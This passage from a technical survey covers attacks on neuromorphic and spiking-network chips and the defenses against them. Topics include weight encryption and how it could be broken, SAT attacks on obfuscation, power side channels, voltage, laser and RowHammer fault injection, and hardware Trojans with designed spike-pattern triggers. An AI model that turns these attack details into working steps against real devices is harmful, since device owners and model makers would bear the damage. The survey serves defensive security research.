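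| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-MNIST | 9.5 million | 37 | 98.1% → 19.7% | 820,000 |
| Gestures | 37.8 million | 17 | 91.7% → 9.1% | 1.7 million |
| Brain signals (2 classes) | 5.6 million | 77 | 86.2% → 48.9% | 1.7 million |
| Braille letters | 570,000 | 10 | 99.0% → 26.4% | 70,000 |
| Spoken digits | 1.5 million | 230 | 65.6% → 19.6% | 200,000 |

Wong and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy as near random. This is true for gestures and brain signals, but on Braille and spoken digits the damaged networks still do considerably better than guessing, which would give 3.6% for the 28 Braille classes and 5% for the 20 spoken digits.

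The chip can use the flipped weights without restoring them first. For a one-bit input x and a flipped bit w′, the circuit multiplies x by w′ and flips the result if x is 1, which gives the same answer as multiplying x by the original bit. This adds no clock cycles but limits the clock to 25 MHz, and the decryption circuit takes up 4.7% of the area.

The researchers report energy savings of 59 to 6,780 times, but only compared with a scheme that encrypts random bits and rewrites them all to decrypt the model. Their method uses more energy per bit, about 14.75 picojoules against 1 for a rewrite. It also uses that energy every time the chip uses an encrypted bit, while a rewrite could last until the device shuts down. On N-MNIST, the savings would disappear after about 1,500 uses. However, rewriting leaves the real weights in memory, where a thief could read them. The method also uses very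 little energy in absolute terms, since using all 37 encrypted bits once takes about as much energy as 23 synaptic operations on Loihi.

### How hard the key is to find

Encrypting so few bits makes the key easier to guess. The first layer of the gesture network has 1,152 weights, of which 17 have flipped signs. Wong and colleagues estimate that a powerful graphics card would need 27 years to try every combination of up to five flips, and 270 million years for up to eight. But in the worst case, restoring only five of the 17 signs brings accuracy back to 40%. They recommend encrypting at least 30 weights in a layer, so the gesture and Braille examples in the table fall short of their own recommendation.

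An attacker could also search in stages by trying every way to flip three of the 1,152 signs, keeping the most accurate version, and continuing from there. There are about 254 million such combinations, and testing each on ten recordings would take about four days at the researchers' estimated speed of 6,900 network runs a second. This works only if three correct flips improve accuracy measurably. The researchers found that no single bit has a large effect, but they don't describe testing this approach.

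They also assume that the attacker can't retrain the network because the training data are private. This may hold for medical recordings, but anyone can record hand gestures. An attacker with a modest set of examples could start from the stolen weights, more than 99.9% of which are correct, and retrain the damaged layer.

The decryption circuit might reveal the key. It switches on only for encrypted bits, which saves energy but makes the chip's power consumption depend on the key. An attacker could try correlation analysis on the power measurements. Wong and colleagues simulated the circuit and do not report a power attack on it.

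### Obfuscation and the reply from CiMSAT

Designers can also rearrange or transform the stored weights so that they are useless to someone who doesn't know the rule. For example, a chip can store some crossbar columns in complement form, with every 1 changed to 0 and every 0 to 1, and keep the choice of columns secret. It can still compute the correct sum, because

Σ x_i w_i = Σ x_i − Σ x_i (1 − w_i)

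The chip counts the incoming spikes and subtracts the complemented column's output from that count. With 32 columns, a thief who has read the cells still has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of complemented columns to consider.

The number is less reassuring if the thief also has a working chip and can see the corrected output of each column. For example, if the cells in one column read 1, 0, 1, a spike on the first row gives an output of 1 when the column is stored normally and 0 when it is stored in complement form. The thief can test each column separately, so 32 tests are enough. The task is harder if the thief can see only the network's final answer.

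Sorrentino and colleagues describe CiMSAT, which automates this kind of reasoning with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. A typical SAT attack finds an input for which the remaining possible keys produce different outputs, gets the correct output from a working chip, and discards every key that doesn't produce it. Analog chips give slightly inexact outputs, so CiMSAT tolerates small errors.

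Its developers tested 176 configurations of 14 obfuscation techniques for in-memory hardware. They broke 90% of the configurations within about 17 minutes and 98% within about a day. The recovered models had high accuracy on standard image sets. Sorrentino and colleagues conclude that obfuscation with a fixed key can't protect a model by itself.

SNNGX also uses a fixed key, so a similar attack would be worth trying on it. Wong and colleagues analyze only brute-force guessing, in which the attacker doesn't choose inputs to rule out keys. A spiking network's thresholds and many time steps would complicate the logical conditions, and we don't know how much this would slow a solver.

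### What it costs to hide power use

A chip can hide its power use by adding random activity or making its activity look constant. Nagarajan and colleagues add dummy neurons that fire at random. With 10% more neurons, the simulated chip used about 10% more power, and its average power revealed less about the network. But an attacker who can repeat an input many times can average out much of the randomness.

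Sapui proposes shifting spikes randomly in time and adding dummy currents to balance real events. These measures reduced the leak from flexible circuits by up to 70%, with little extra power. If that means the useful signal shrinks to 30% of its former size, a correlation attack needs roughly 11 times as many traces (1/0.3²). An attack like the one by Probst and colleagues would then need about 22,000 traces instead of 2,000, so a determined attacker would take longer but could still succeed.

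Probst and colleagues suggest masking and shuffling, two standard defenses from cryptography. Masking splits each secret value into random parts and computes on them separately, while shuffling changes the order of operations each time. Masking gives stronger protection than shuffling in principle but adds circuits and switching. *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* proposes two defenses for digital in-memory accelerators, Balanced Obfuscated-path and Glitch Aware. The researchers extracted weights from an unprotected design, then found that both defenses made it significantly more resistant.

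Such defenses can undermine the reason for using a neuromorphic chip. The chip saves energy by doing little when there are few spikes, so its power use reveals how active it is. To hide the number of spikes completely, it would have to use as much power in quiet moments as in busy ones, and a doorbell camera's battery would drain as fast on an empty street as on a crowded one.

Partial protection uses less energy than full protection, and how much the added energy matters depends on how much power the rest of the device draws. The gesture network in the energy attack by Raptis and Stratigopoulos used an estimated 9 millijoules per recording for synaptic operations, and an idle Loihi system drew 29 milliwatts. At one recording a second, a defense that made synaptic operations use 1.9 times as much energy would raise total energy use by about 21%, and one that made them use 4.5 times as much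 would raise it by 83%. On a chip with very low idle power, the increases would be closer to 90% and 350%.

A maker of cheap motion sensors probably wouldn't accept either increase to protect a model that a competitor could train in a week. The smaller increase might be worthwhile for a medical implant whose model was trained on rare patient data. But the maker should first encrypt any external memory that holds the weights, because copying that memory is much easier than recording thousands of power traces.

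## Faults caused by voltage, light and repeated memory writes

An attacker who can measure a chip's supply current can often change its supply voltage too. Fault injection means deliberately causing errors by changing the voltage or by using a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or repeated memory accesses. The goal may be a wrong answer, higher energy use or a lasting change to the stored model.

### Tools for causing faults

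*SoK*, an introduction to fault injection by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), gives rough costs and success rates drawn from retail prices and published experiments on conventional chips.

| Method | Equipment cost | Reported success rate | Area affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voltage or clock glitch | $50 to $600 | 1.4% | Usually the whole chip |
| Electromagnetic pulse | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% | A small region |
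| Laser | $500 to over $50,000 | About 100% | As little as one bit |
| RowHammer | None | Not given | Neighboring rows of DRAM |

In a clocked digital circuit, each calculation has to finish before the next clock tick. A lower voltage slows the transistors, so a register may store a value before it is correct. A laser can flip a single bit by creating currents in the silicon, but the attacker first has to remove the chip's packaging. Hackers have used voltage or clock glitches on a SpaceX Starlink terminal and on the Nintendo Switch.

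A digital neuromorphic chip stores its thresholds as numbers, so a small drop in supply voltage doesn't change them. A larger drop might corrupt a neuron's potential or make the chip lose a spike. An analog neuron is more directly exposed because its threshold is itself a voltage, which the circuit often derives from the supply.

### How the supply voltage changes an analog neuron

Nagarajan, Li and colleagues simulated two analog neuron circuits in *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks* (2022), each with a 1-volt supply and a 0.5-volt threshold. In the Axon Hillock neuron, input current charges a capacitor until its voltage passes the switching point of an inverter, a simple logic gate, and that switching point changes with the supply voltage. The voltage-amplifier neuron compares its potential with a separate reference voltage, but two resistors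 derive this reference from the same supply, so it changes too.

The supply also affects the circuit that delivers the input spikes.

| Supply | Current in each input spike | Threshold, Axon Hillock | Threshold, voltage amplifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 V | 136 nA (−32%) | −17.9% | −18.0% |
| 1.0 V | 200 nA | 0.5 V | 0.5 V |
| 1.2 V | 264 nA (+32%) | +16.8% | +17.1% |

A simplified Axon Hillock neuron shows how these changes combine. An input spike of 200 nanoamperes lasting 25 nanoseconds raises the voltage on a 1-picofarad capacitor by 5 millivolts, so the neuron needs 100 spikes to reach 0.5 volts. If the supply drops to 0.8 volts, the number of spikes needed depends on which parts of the circuit share that supply.

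| Parts affected by the drop | Rise per input spike | Threshold | Input spikes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.0 mV | 0.50 V | 100 |
| Neuron only | 5.0 mV | 0.41 V | 82 |
| Input circuit only | 3.4 mV | 0.50 V | 148 |
| Both | 3.4 mV | 0.41 V | 121 |

The full circuit simulation gave similar results for each effect alone. The neuron fired 17.9% sooner with only the lower threshold and 53.7% later with only the weaker input. The two effects partly cancel when both parts share a supply.

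Suppose a doorbell has one output neuron for "person" and one for "nobody", which receive 9,000 and 8,000 input spikes. Each fires once per 100 input spikes, so they fire 90 and 80 times and the doorbell reports a person. If an attacker lowers only the "nobody" neuron's threshold, so that it fires once per 82 input spikes, it fires 97 times and the doorbell reports nobody. If the attacker lowers both thresholds equally, the counts become 109 and 97, and the doorbell still reports a person. A change across the whole chip therefore may not cause an error in a layer this simple. It can do more harm in a network where some neurons suppress others, because the balance between them may shift.

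### Five attacks on a simulated network

Nagarajan and colleagues tested the effect in software on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. It has 100 excitatory neurons, which raise the potential of other neurons, and 100 inhibitory neurons, which lower it. When an excitatory neuron fires, it activates its inhibitory partner, which suppresses all the other excitatory neurons. The researchers changed the network's thresholds and input strength by up to 20%, in line with the circuit simulations.

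Without an attack, accuracy was 75.92%. The researchers report losses of up to 85.65%, which must be percentages of that baseline, since a loss of 85.65 percentage points would put accuracy below zero. The last column of the table converts the losses on that basis.

| Attack | Part affected | Attacker's knowledge | Largest loss | Remaining accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Input circuits | White-box | 1.5% | 74.8% |
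| 2 | Excitatory thresholds | White-box | 7.32% | 70.4% |
| 3 | Inhibitory thresholds | White-box | 84.52% | 11.8% |
| 4 | All thresholds | White-box | 85.65% | 10.9% |
| 5 | Whole supply | Black-box | 84.93% | 11.4% |

Random guessing among ten digits would be 10% accurate, so the last three attacks made the network almost useless. The first four attacks are white-box because the attacker has to know where each part is on the chip and disturb only that part, for example with a laser. The fifth requires only control of the external power supply, which makes it the most practical.

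The researchers applied the faults while the network was learning. Their results are relevant to devices that learn on the chip, but we can infer little from them about how a brief voltage drop would affect a trained network.

### Why the largest losses are doubtful

An extended version of the paper, *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures*, gives a reason to doubt the largest losses. The software network uses negative voltages, as biological neurons do. Its inhibitory neurons have a threshold of −40 millivolts and reset to −45, so their potential has to rise only 5 millivolts for them to fire again. Lowering the threshold by 20%, or 8 millivolts, would put it at −48, below the reset voltage, and a neuron that had just fired could fire again without any new input.

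In the circuit, by contrast, the voltage-amplifier neuron resets to 0 and has a threshold of 0.5 volts, so lowering the threshold by 20% shortens the rise by only 20%.

The extended version tested both interpretations. Changing the distance between reset and threshold by as much as 50% caused a loss of at most 2.7%, but changing the threshold value itself by 20% again caused a loss of 85.65%. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from how the researchers translated the circuit results into the software network, and a real drop from 1 volt to 0.8 might do far less harm.

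Other results are also hard to reconcile. The extended version says that the whole-supply attack used the milder interpretation, yet it reports the same 84.93% loss as the original paper. Separately, the two parts of that attack caused losses of only 1.9% and 2.7%. The extended version also adds an attack during only part of training. Disturbing the excitatory layer for a quarter of training caused a 28% loss, while disturbing it throughout caused only a 7.32% loss.

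### Laser and voltage tests on real chips

Both papers propose using lasers to disturb one part of a chip, but the researchers only simulated the resulting change in threshold. The extended version cites work by Breier and colleagues, who used laser faults to make conventional neural networks misclassify images. We don't know whether a laser could change the threshold of an analog neuron by a chosen amount without disturbing the neurons around it.

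Sorrentino and colleagues write that direct demonstrations of fault attacks on fabricated neuromorphic platforms "remain limited". Their discussion of fault injection includes no voltage-glitch, laser or radiation test on Loihi, TrueNorth, Akida or Speck. Their survey covers security, so it may omit radiation tests that engineers ran to check reliability, for instance before using a chip in space.

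A glitch test on a development kit would be fairly cheap. A researcher could briefly lower the AKD1500's core voltage below its permitted minimum of 0.76 volts while the chip classified known inputs, and record which answers changed. The timing of the drop would probably matter, because a short glitch could corrupt many updates during a burst of spikes but might do nothing when there is little activity.

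### Defenses against voltage changes

Nagarajan and colleagues also simulated several defenses.

| Defense | Effect | Added cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input circuit with a constant output | Input spikes stay the same size | 3% power |
| Stable reference for the voltage-amplifier neuron | Threshold varies by only 0.56% | 65% area in a 200-neuron network |
| Wider transistor in the Axon Hillock neuron | Threshold falls by 5.2% at 0.8 V, and accuracy by 3.49% | 25% power |
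| Comparator with its own reference in the Axon Hillock neuron | Threshold no longer depends on the supply | 11% power |
| Dummy neuron in each layer | Detects a local voltage change | About 1% power and 1% area |

The 65% figure would shrink on a larger chip, because many neurons could share one reference circuit. But the cited design covers supply voltages from 0.85 to 1 volt, so its accuracy at the 0.8 and 1.2 volts used in the attacks is uncertain.

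A dummy neuron receives a fixed stream of spikes, so it should always fire at the same rate. The chip raises an alarm if the neuron's output count changes by 10% or more. The simulation counts spikes over 100 milliseconds, which is probably too long to detect a short glitch. A voltage glitch that changed the firing rate by 20% for 1 millisecond would change the total by only 0.2%. Nagarajan and colleagues also say that the method works only against local changes, so it doesn't protect against the black-box attack on the whole supply. A conventional voltage monitor that resets the chip when the supply leaves its permitted range would complement it well.

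The extended version adds defenses that need no new circuits, such as changing the learning settings or the number of neurons. These defenses recovered 30–47% of the lost accuracy, but only for the two attacks that reduced accuracy by 1.9% and 2.7%, so the gain was about one percentage point.

### Flipping bits in stored weights

A voltage disturbance usually ends when the supply returns to normal, but a flipped bit in memory lasts until it is overwritten. The damage depends on which bit flips. Suppose a chip stores weights as signed 8-bit integers and divides them by 128 to recover the weights. It stores a weight of about 0.60 as 77, or 01001101 in binary.

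| Flipped bit | New integer | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 76 | 0.59 |
| Second highest | 13 | 0.10 |
| Highest (the sign) | −51 | −0.40 |

Flipping the lowest bit would rarely matter, but flipping the highest turns a connection that excites the neuron into one that inhibits it.

Attackers can flip bits without touching the hardware by using RowHammer, a technique discovered in 2014. DRAM stores bits as small charges in closely packed rows. Reading one row repeatedly makes cells in the neighboring rows leak, and a bit flips if its cell loses too much charge before the memory refreshes it. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which as few as 139,000 reads were enough. The attacker has to run software on the machine and get the target data into a vulnerable part of memory.

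Recent bit-flip studies mostly concern conventional networks. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping a single chosen sign bit reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by 99.4%. The attacker needed no training data or gradient-based search, while an earlier attack needed data and 11 flips for a similar effect. In November, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) examined attacks on conventional networks whose weights the attacker doesn't know.

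Sorrentino and colleagues describe the Targeted Bit Trojan, an attack that flips a few weight bits in a conventional network so that the network misclassifies inputs with a chosen trigger but otherwise works normally. A similar attack on a doorbell's spiking network could be hard to notice, because the owner would see no general loss of accuracy.

RowHammer doesn't transfer easily to neuromorphic chips, because many of them keep their weights in on-chip SRAM, which stores bits differently from DRAM. An attacker could still flip a bit in the host computer's DRAM before the host sends the weights to the chip. The chip would then load the damaged model and use it until the next reload.

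### Flipping bits in thresholds

Attackers can also flip bits in a neuron's stored threshold. Raptis and Stratigopoulos discuss EOS, a 2024 attack that uses RowHammer-style flips in the threshold parameters to make neurons fire more readily. Like the altered inputs that the same researchers studied, EOS is meant to waste energy, but it changes the model instead of the input.

Suppose a neuron without a leak has a threshold of 100, which the chip stores as 01100100. Flipping the bit worth 64 lowers the threshold to 36. With the same input, the neuron now fires about 2.8 times as often and causes proportionally more synaptic operations. If the attacker does the same in the next layer, that layer receives about 2.8 times as many spikes and needs only 36% as much input to fire, so its spike count could rise by a factor of about 7.7. The increase would be smaller if neurons already fire close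 to their maximum rate.

Choosing the wrong bit can have the opposite effect. Flipping the unused top bit would raise the threshold from 100 to 228 and make the neuron fire less than half as often.

Developers often use one threshold for an entire layer, so a single stored value may control thousands of neurons. Changing it affects them all equally, which may leave the network's answer unchanged, as in the doorbell example with two equally lowered thresholds. This suits an attacker who wants to drain a battery unnoticed. An alarm for unusually high spike rates inside the network might still reveal the attack. The device could also periodically compare its stored thresholds with a protected copy, which would take little memory and computation because there are so few of them.

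### Heating a neighboring memory cell

Resistive RAM has a different weakness from DRAM. In Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroHammer*, repeated writes to one cell heat the cells next to it until one of them switches. The researchers simulated this in a crossbar of five rows and five columns:

1. The attacker sets the central cell to low resistance, so that a large current flows through it, and keeps sending it 1.05-volt pulses.
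2. Each pulse heats the thin conducting path inside the cell, and some of the heat reaches the neighboring cells.
3. Cells in the same row or column also receive half the voltage of each pulse. Controllers commonly apply this half voltage to the unselected wires to limit stray currents. At normal temperature it isn't enough to switch a cell.
4. Heat makes the charged defects in the cell's material move exponentially faster. The half-voltage pulses gradually change the warm neighbor's resistance until its stored bit flips.

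The researchers estimated a neighbor's temperature as

T = T₀ + αR_thP

where T₀ is the surrounding temperature, P the power in the hammered cell, R_th its thermal resistance and α the share of the temperature rise that reaches the neighbor. If the hammered cell heats up by 500 degrees and α is 0.1, the neighbor heats up by 50.

A cell that switches from high to low resistance acts much like one stuck at its highest conductance, so a single flip could turn a weight near zero into one of the largest in the network.

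Sorrentino and colleagues say that NeuroHammer could flip 70% of the targeted bits with fewer than 10,000 accesses. The number depends heavily on conditions, with longer pulses, closer cells and higher surrounding temperatures all reducing the number of pulses needed. Staudigl and colleagues varied the spacing from 10 to 90 nanometers and expect the problem to grow as manufacturers pack cells more densely.

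A 2024 follow-up, NVM-Flip, simulated what such flips could do to a computer that uses this kind of memory. In the simulation, it took more than 40,000 writes to cause a memory fault, or about 0.04 seconds at a million writes a second. One flipped bit in the processor's cache was enough to corrupt an RSA digital signature and reveal the secret key. This result doesn't show how a flip would affect a spiking network.

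The evidence in the survey includes no demonstration of NeuroHammer on a physical crossbar. Staudigl and colleagues simulated the attack using a model without random differences between devices, and their results depend on the materials and on how well heat spreads. They also simulated a passive crossbar, which has no transistor at each cell. Many RRAM arrays have these transistors, which can keep most of the half voltage away from unselected cells and would probably make the attack much harder.

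The attacker also needs a way to write to the same cell thousands of times. A chip that only runs a trained network mostly reads its weights, at voltages too low to change them. With on-chip learning, an attacker might be able to find inputs that repeatedly strengthen one connection. The learning rule would still have to produce enough strong pulses, and a well-designed controller could limit writes to each cell.

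### Random faults and chosen faults

Many researchers have tested how well SNNs tolerate random faults from aging, radiation or imperfect manufacturing. A good result doesn't show that a network is secure, because a network can tolerate many random faults and still fail after one chosen by an attacker.

Suppose an output neuron has a threshold of 1.0. It receives 0.01 from each of 80 neurons and 0.5 from one other neuron, for a total of 1.3. If ten of those 81 neurons fail at random, the one that sends 0.5 survives about 88% of the time. The total is then 1.2, and the output neuron still fires. An attacker who knows the weights can disable just that one neuron, which reduces the total to 0.8 and stops the output neuron from firing.

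Changing chosen bits also does far more damage than changing random ones in larger simulated networks. In the encryption scheme by Wong and colleagues, changing 17 chosen sign bits damaged the gesture network about as much as changing 1.7 million random bits. An attacker who can write to memory could use the scheme's search method to destroy a model instead of protecting it.

Which bits an attack flips can also matter more than how many it flips. *DeepHammer* (2020), a RowHammer attack on conventional networks, needed to flip a precise set of bits. Extra flips reduced the damage, so hammering memory at random wasn't an adequate substitute.

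*Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm* (2026) describes an algorithm with strong tolerance to lost neurons. The algorithm solves scientific equations on a mesh of points, with a group of neurons for each point. Its accuracy didn't change until the share of removed neurons reached a limit, which was higher when each point had more neurons. But with 1,000 points and 8 neurons per point, an attacker could remove every neuron for one point by disabling only 0.1% of the total. We can't tell from the paper's results for scattered losses how well the algorithm would handle this.

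Random faults can also be harmful. *Migrate Computation, Not Data* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which permanent faults in only 0.012% of an accelerator's processing elements halved its accuracy. In the paper's own simulations of a many-core chip, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by more than half when 30% of the cores had faults. The damage depends on the type and location of the faults as well as their number.

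Reliability tests that help designers decide where to add protection can also help an attacker decide where to aim a laser. *Reliability Analysis of a Spiking Neural Network Hardware Accelerator* describes fault injection into a spiking design on an FPGA, which identified the parts that need protection and those that tolerate faults.

### Dropout, spare neurons and checksums

Spyrou and colleagues developed a fault-tolerance scheme for SNNs in *Neuron Fault Tolerance in Spiking Neural Networks* (2021). They first trained the network with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not depend on any one of them. This made some neuron faults harmless without adding hardware. For the remaining faults in the hidden layers, they proposed circuits that detect a faulty neuron and limit its effect.

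They used three copies of each output neuron and took a majority vote. The output neurons made up only 0.57% of one test network and 0.04% of the other, so tripling them would add little to either network's size. The tests were simulations on N-MNIST and the gesture dataset, and the full hardware overhead is still unknown.

If three copies each fail independently 1% of the time, a majority fails only about 0.03% of the time. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who can disable two copies on purpose. A voltage drop may also affect all three copies together, and a flipped weight in an earlier layer would give them all the same wrong input, so the vote would produce the wrong answer.

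Checksums can protect the weights in a crossbar. In a simple version, an extra column stores the sum of the weights in each row. If two columns hold the weights 2 and 3 in one row and 1 and 4 in the next, the checksum column holds 5 in both rows. When both rows receive a spike, the two columns produce 3 and 7, and the checksum column produces their sum, 10. If a fault changes the weight 3 to 1, the second column produces 5 instead of 7. The two outputs then add up to 8, which doesn't match the checksum column's 10, so the chip detects the error.

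A second checksum can show which column is wrong, so the chip can correct the result. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a design by Parrini and colleagues that uses two checksum blocks and recovered more than 90% of the model's accuracy with a moderate delay. On an analog chip, the checksum comparison has to allow for normal noise, so very small changes may go undetected.

An attacker who can rewrite the weights may be able to rewrite the checksums to match. For weights that a host loads into the chip, a cryptographic signature is safer, because the attacker can't produce a valid one without the secret key. But the chip usually checks a signature only when it loads the model, so it wouldn't detect a bit that flips later. A device could reload a signed copy whenever a checksum fails.

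General methods such as error-correcting memory and duplicate circuits are also available, but *RescueSNN* (2023) describes the area and energy they need as huge. Ordinary error-correcting memory can typically repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two, so an attacker who can flip three chosen bits in the same word may get past it.

### SpikeRelay

Cao and colleagues designed SpikeRelay, a recovery scheme for chips with many cores. They estimate that if each core has a 0.1% chance of a permanent fault, a chip with 4,096 cores, such as TrueNorth, has a 98% chance of at least one. The usual remedy is to copy a faulty core's neurons and weights to a healthy core, but this fails when the healthy cores have little free memory.

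SpikeRelay leaves the weights and potentials in the faulty core, whose memory and network connection can still work if only its arithmetic unit has failed. A healthy core receives the spikes meant for the faulty one, reads the weights and potentials over the chip's internal network, calculates the updates and writes the new potentials back.

On a simulated 1,024-core chip similar to Loihi, with 92.2% of the memory in use and faults in half the cores, SpikeRelay kept all the affected neurons working. The best alternative saved only 22.1% of them. Setting up the recovery took fewer than 100 clock cycles. At that fault rate, the busiest core needed about 27% more time, which is a lower bound because the simulation ignored congestion on the internal network. With about 99% of the memory in use, recovery fell to roughly 74%.

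Cao and colleagues built SpikeRelay for faults caused by aging, and it assumes that the chip has already identified the faulty core. A voltage glitch may end before any diagnosis starts and may affect the healthy cores too. SpikeRelay also does not protect against flipped bits in the weights, because it keeps using the faulty core's memory. The healthy core would read the corrupted weights and calculate a wrong result.

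## Hardware Trojans added before the chip is delivered

Someone who alters a chip's design before manufacture can put the same weakness into every copy, whereas an attacker with a laser or a voltage glitcher has to reach each device separately.

A hardware Trojan usually has two parts. The trigger is a circuit that detects a chosen condition, such as an unusual input, and the payload is the circuit that then does the damage. In a doorbell, the trigger might be a rare sequence of spikes from one neuron, and the payload might make the "nobody" neuron fire constantly. Some Trojans have no trigger and are always active.

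### Who could add one

Chip designers buy ready-made circuit blocks, use other companies' design software and send the finished layout to a foundry. *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) points out that a supplier of circuit blocks, a member of the design team or the foundry could each add a Trojan. Designers might notice a Trojan in the early design code when they check their work. Someone who edits the final layout avoids those checks but may first have to work out which wires to tap.

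One person may be enough to insert a Trojan. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as either a single foundry employee with access to the design files or an outsider who intercepts them on the way to the foundry.

Attackers can also insert Trojans through design software. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes a Trojan that is added while the FINN software turns a trained network into an FPGA circuit, leaving the original model and its weights unchanged. A counter triggers the Trojan, so the attacker doesn't need to supply a special input, and one version of the payload swaps output scores. The Trojan went undetected throughout the design process and lowered accuracy as intended on a real FPGA board. The network tested was conventional rather than spiking.

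A foundry can also sabotage a chip without adding a circuit. *Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans* (2009) describes small process changes that make transistors wear out early, though the chip still performs within the accepted range when new.

### Rare patterns and noisy devices

Neurons in a spiking network fire rarely, so a short burst of spikes can make a good trigger. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of time steps, each 1 millisecond long, and its spikes are independent. The pattern 1010101010, where 1 is a spike, starts at any given step with a probability of

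0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 1 in 10 billion

A circuit that checked for the pattern every millisecond would see it by chance about once every four months. If the neuron fired in 5% of steps, the circuit would see it by chance about 21 times a day, but doubling the pattern's length would reduce that to about once in 500 years. Real spikes aren't independent, and a strongly driven neuron may fire in a regular rhythm, so an attacker should test the pattern on real data.

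In an analog chip, normal manufacturing variation can hide a Trojan's payload. Suppose a Trojan diverts 1% of the current in a crossbar column, while ordinary columns differ from one another by 5%. Repeating the measurement gives a more precise value for that column but doesn't show whether a Trojan or manufacturing variation caused the 1% loss.

### A Trojan in one neuron

In *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), Raptis, Kling and colleagues designed a Trojan that takes up little more space than a single neuron. In their scenario, the attacker is the chip's maker, which trains a network in the cloud for a customer that has private event data but lacks the computers to train one itself.

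1. While designing the chip, the attacker adds the trigger and payload to one hardware neuron.
2. After training the customer's network, the attacker simulates it with one neuron at a time saturated, meaning that it fires at every time step. This shows which neuron does the most damage when saturated.
3. The attacker chooses a spike pattern that this neuron never produces on the customer's data, and computes an input that makes the neuron produce it.
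4. The attacker alters the compiler, the software that assigns the network's neurons to the hardware, so that the damaging neuron runs on the hardware neuron with the Trojan. The attacker also stores the pattern on the chip.
5. After delivery, anyone who knows the trigger input can present it to the device. The neuron produces the pattern, and the payload then makes it fire at every step, whatever the later inputs are.

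Saturating a neuron usually does more harm than silencing it. In the gesture network, 22,877 of the 25,099 neurons changed at least one correct answer when saturated, but only 2,501 did when silenced. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost when the most damaging neuron in a layer was saturated.

| Layer | N-MNIST (98.2% normally) | Gestures (86.4%) | Spoken digits (76.6%) |
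| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0 | 69.3 | 71.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 66.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 77.3 | 70.2 |
| 4 | 89.3 | 77.3 | 72.1 |
| 5 | 89.3 | — | — |

A defender could inspect every neuron in the last layer of each network, the obvious target, because it has only one neuron per class. On N-MNIST, the attacker can do as much damage from the fourth layer, which has 84 neurons, as from the last. The first three layers would be poor targets.

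For the gesture network, Raptis and colleagues chose a neuron in the first layer and the pattern 1010101010. An optimization program found a 15-millisecond trigger input in about two minutes. After the trigger, the network incorrectly classified a clockwise left-arm movement as a right-hand wave.

The pattern never appeared in the 1,341 recordings of the gesture dataset, but these total only about 32 minutes (1.45 seconds each), and a doorbell runs all day. An accidental match would disable the network and might expose the Trojan. The circuit stores the activation in a latch, which normally loses its contents without power, so restarting the device would probably restore the network.

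The researchers supplied the trigger as digital events. Like the events that SpikeFool adds, these would be hard to reproduce with light.

### The FPGA test

The trigger circuit keeps the neuron's most recent outputs in a shift register and compares them with the stored pattern. In the digital version, the payload sends a false spike from the Trojan neuron at every time step and leaves the other neurons alone. In the analog version, a switch bypasses one transistor, so the neuron's capacitor keeps charging without any input. The researchers tested the analog version only in a circuit simulation.

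They ran the digital version on an FPGA, with a network that recognizes the four suits of playing cards from event-camera data. Triggering the Trojan made the network answer "hearts" every time, which reduced its accuracy from 85% to 25%.

The Trojan increased the number of lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic units, by 0.138%, from 44,704 to 44,766. Power rose by 0.028%, from 3.516 to 3.517 watts. That percentage doesn't reliably predict the increase on a finished chip, which may draw far less power than the FPGA. Speck draws 5 milliwatts, so an extra milliwatt would be a fifth of its power. A purpose-built version of the Trojan would probably use much less than a milliwatt, but its share of the chip's power could still exceed 0.028%.

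A chip maker that also trains the network could instead plant a backdoor in the weights without changing the hardware. The advantage of a hardware Trojan is that a customer who examines the weights will find nothing wrong.

### NeuroAttack

An earlier Trojan changes weights instead of saturating a neuron. *NeuroAttack* (Venceslai, Marchisio and colleagues, 2020) used gradients to find the most damaging bits in a network's weights. Flipping about 30 bits ruined two networks for handwritten digits, and flipping 4 reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 79% to about 10%. The Trojan has a small switch at each of these bits that can flip it. Each switch needs 18 transistors, for a total of 540 for the digit networks and 72 for the CIFAR-10 network.

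Noise added to the image triggers the Trojan by driving a chosen neuron's output above a threshold. In a spiking version, a circuit would count the neuron's spikes. The table shows how many of 10,000 test images activated the Trojan.

| Network | Layer of the chosen neuron | With added noise | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, convolutional | First | 10,000 | 0 |
| Digits, convolutional | Second | 7,585 | 5 |
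| Digits, fully connected | First | 9,904 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | First | 10,000 | 4 |

Accidental activations matter less here than in the saturation attack because the spiking design clears its counter after every input, so a false activation affects only one answer. However, the attacker has to add the noise to every image they want the network to misclassify.

There is little evidence from spiking networks. Venceslai and colleagues built no hardware, and they applied the results from conventional networks to spiking ones by arguing that a neuron's spike rate is proportional to the output of its conventional counterpart.

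### Silencing converters to expose the weights

Other Trojans help an attacker steal the model. Wu and colleagues simulated one for analog accelerators whose converters turn each column's current into a train of spikes. A larger current makes a converter spike faster, and the spiking shows up in the chip's power use. Many converters normally work at once, so their signals overlap. Probst and colleagues faced a similar overlap in their FPGA attack and had to hold a probe over a single neuron.

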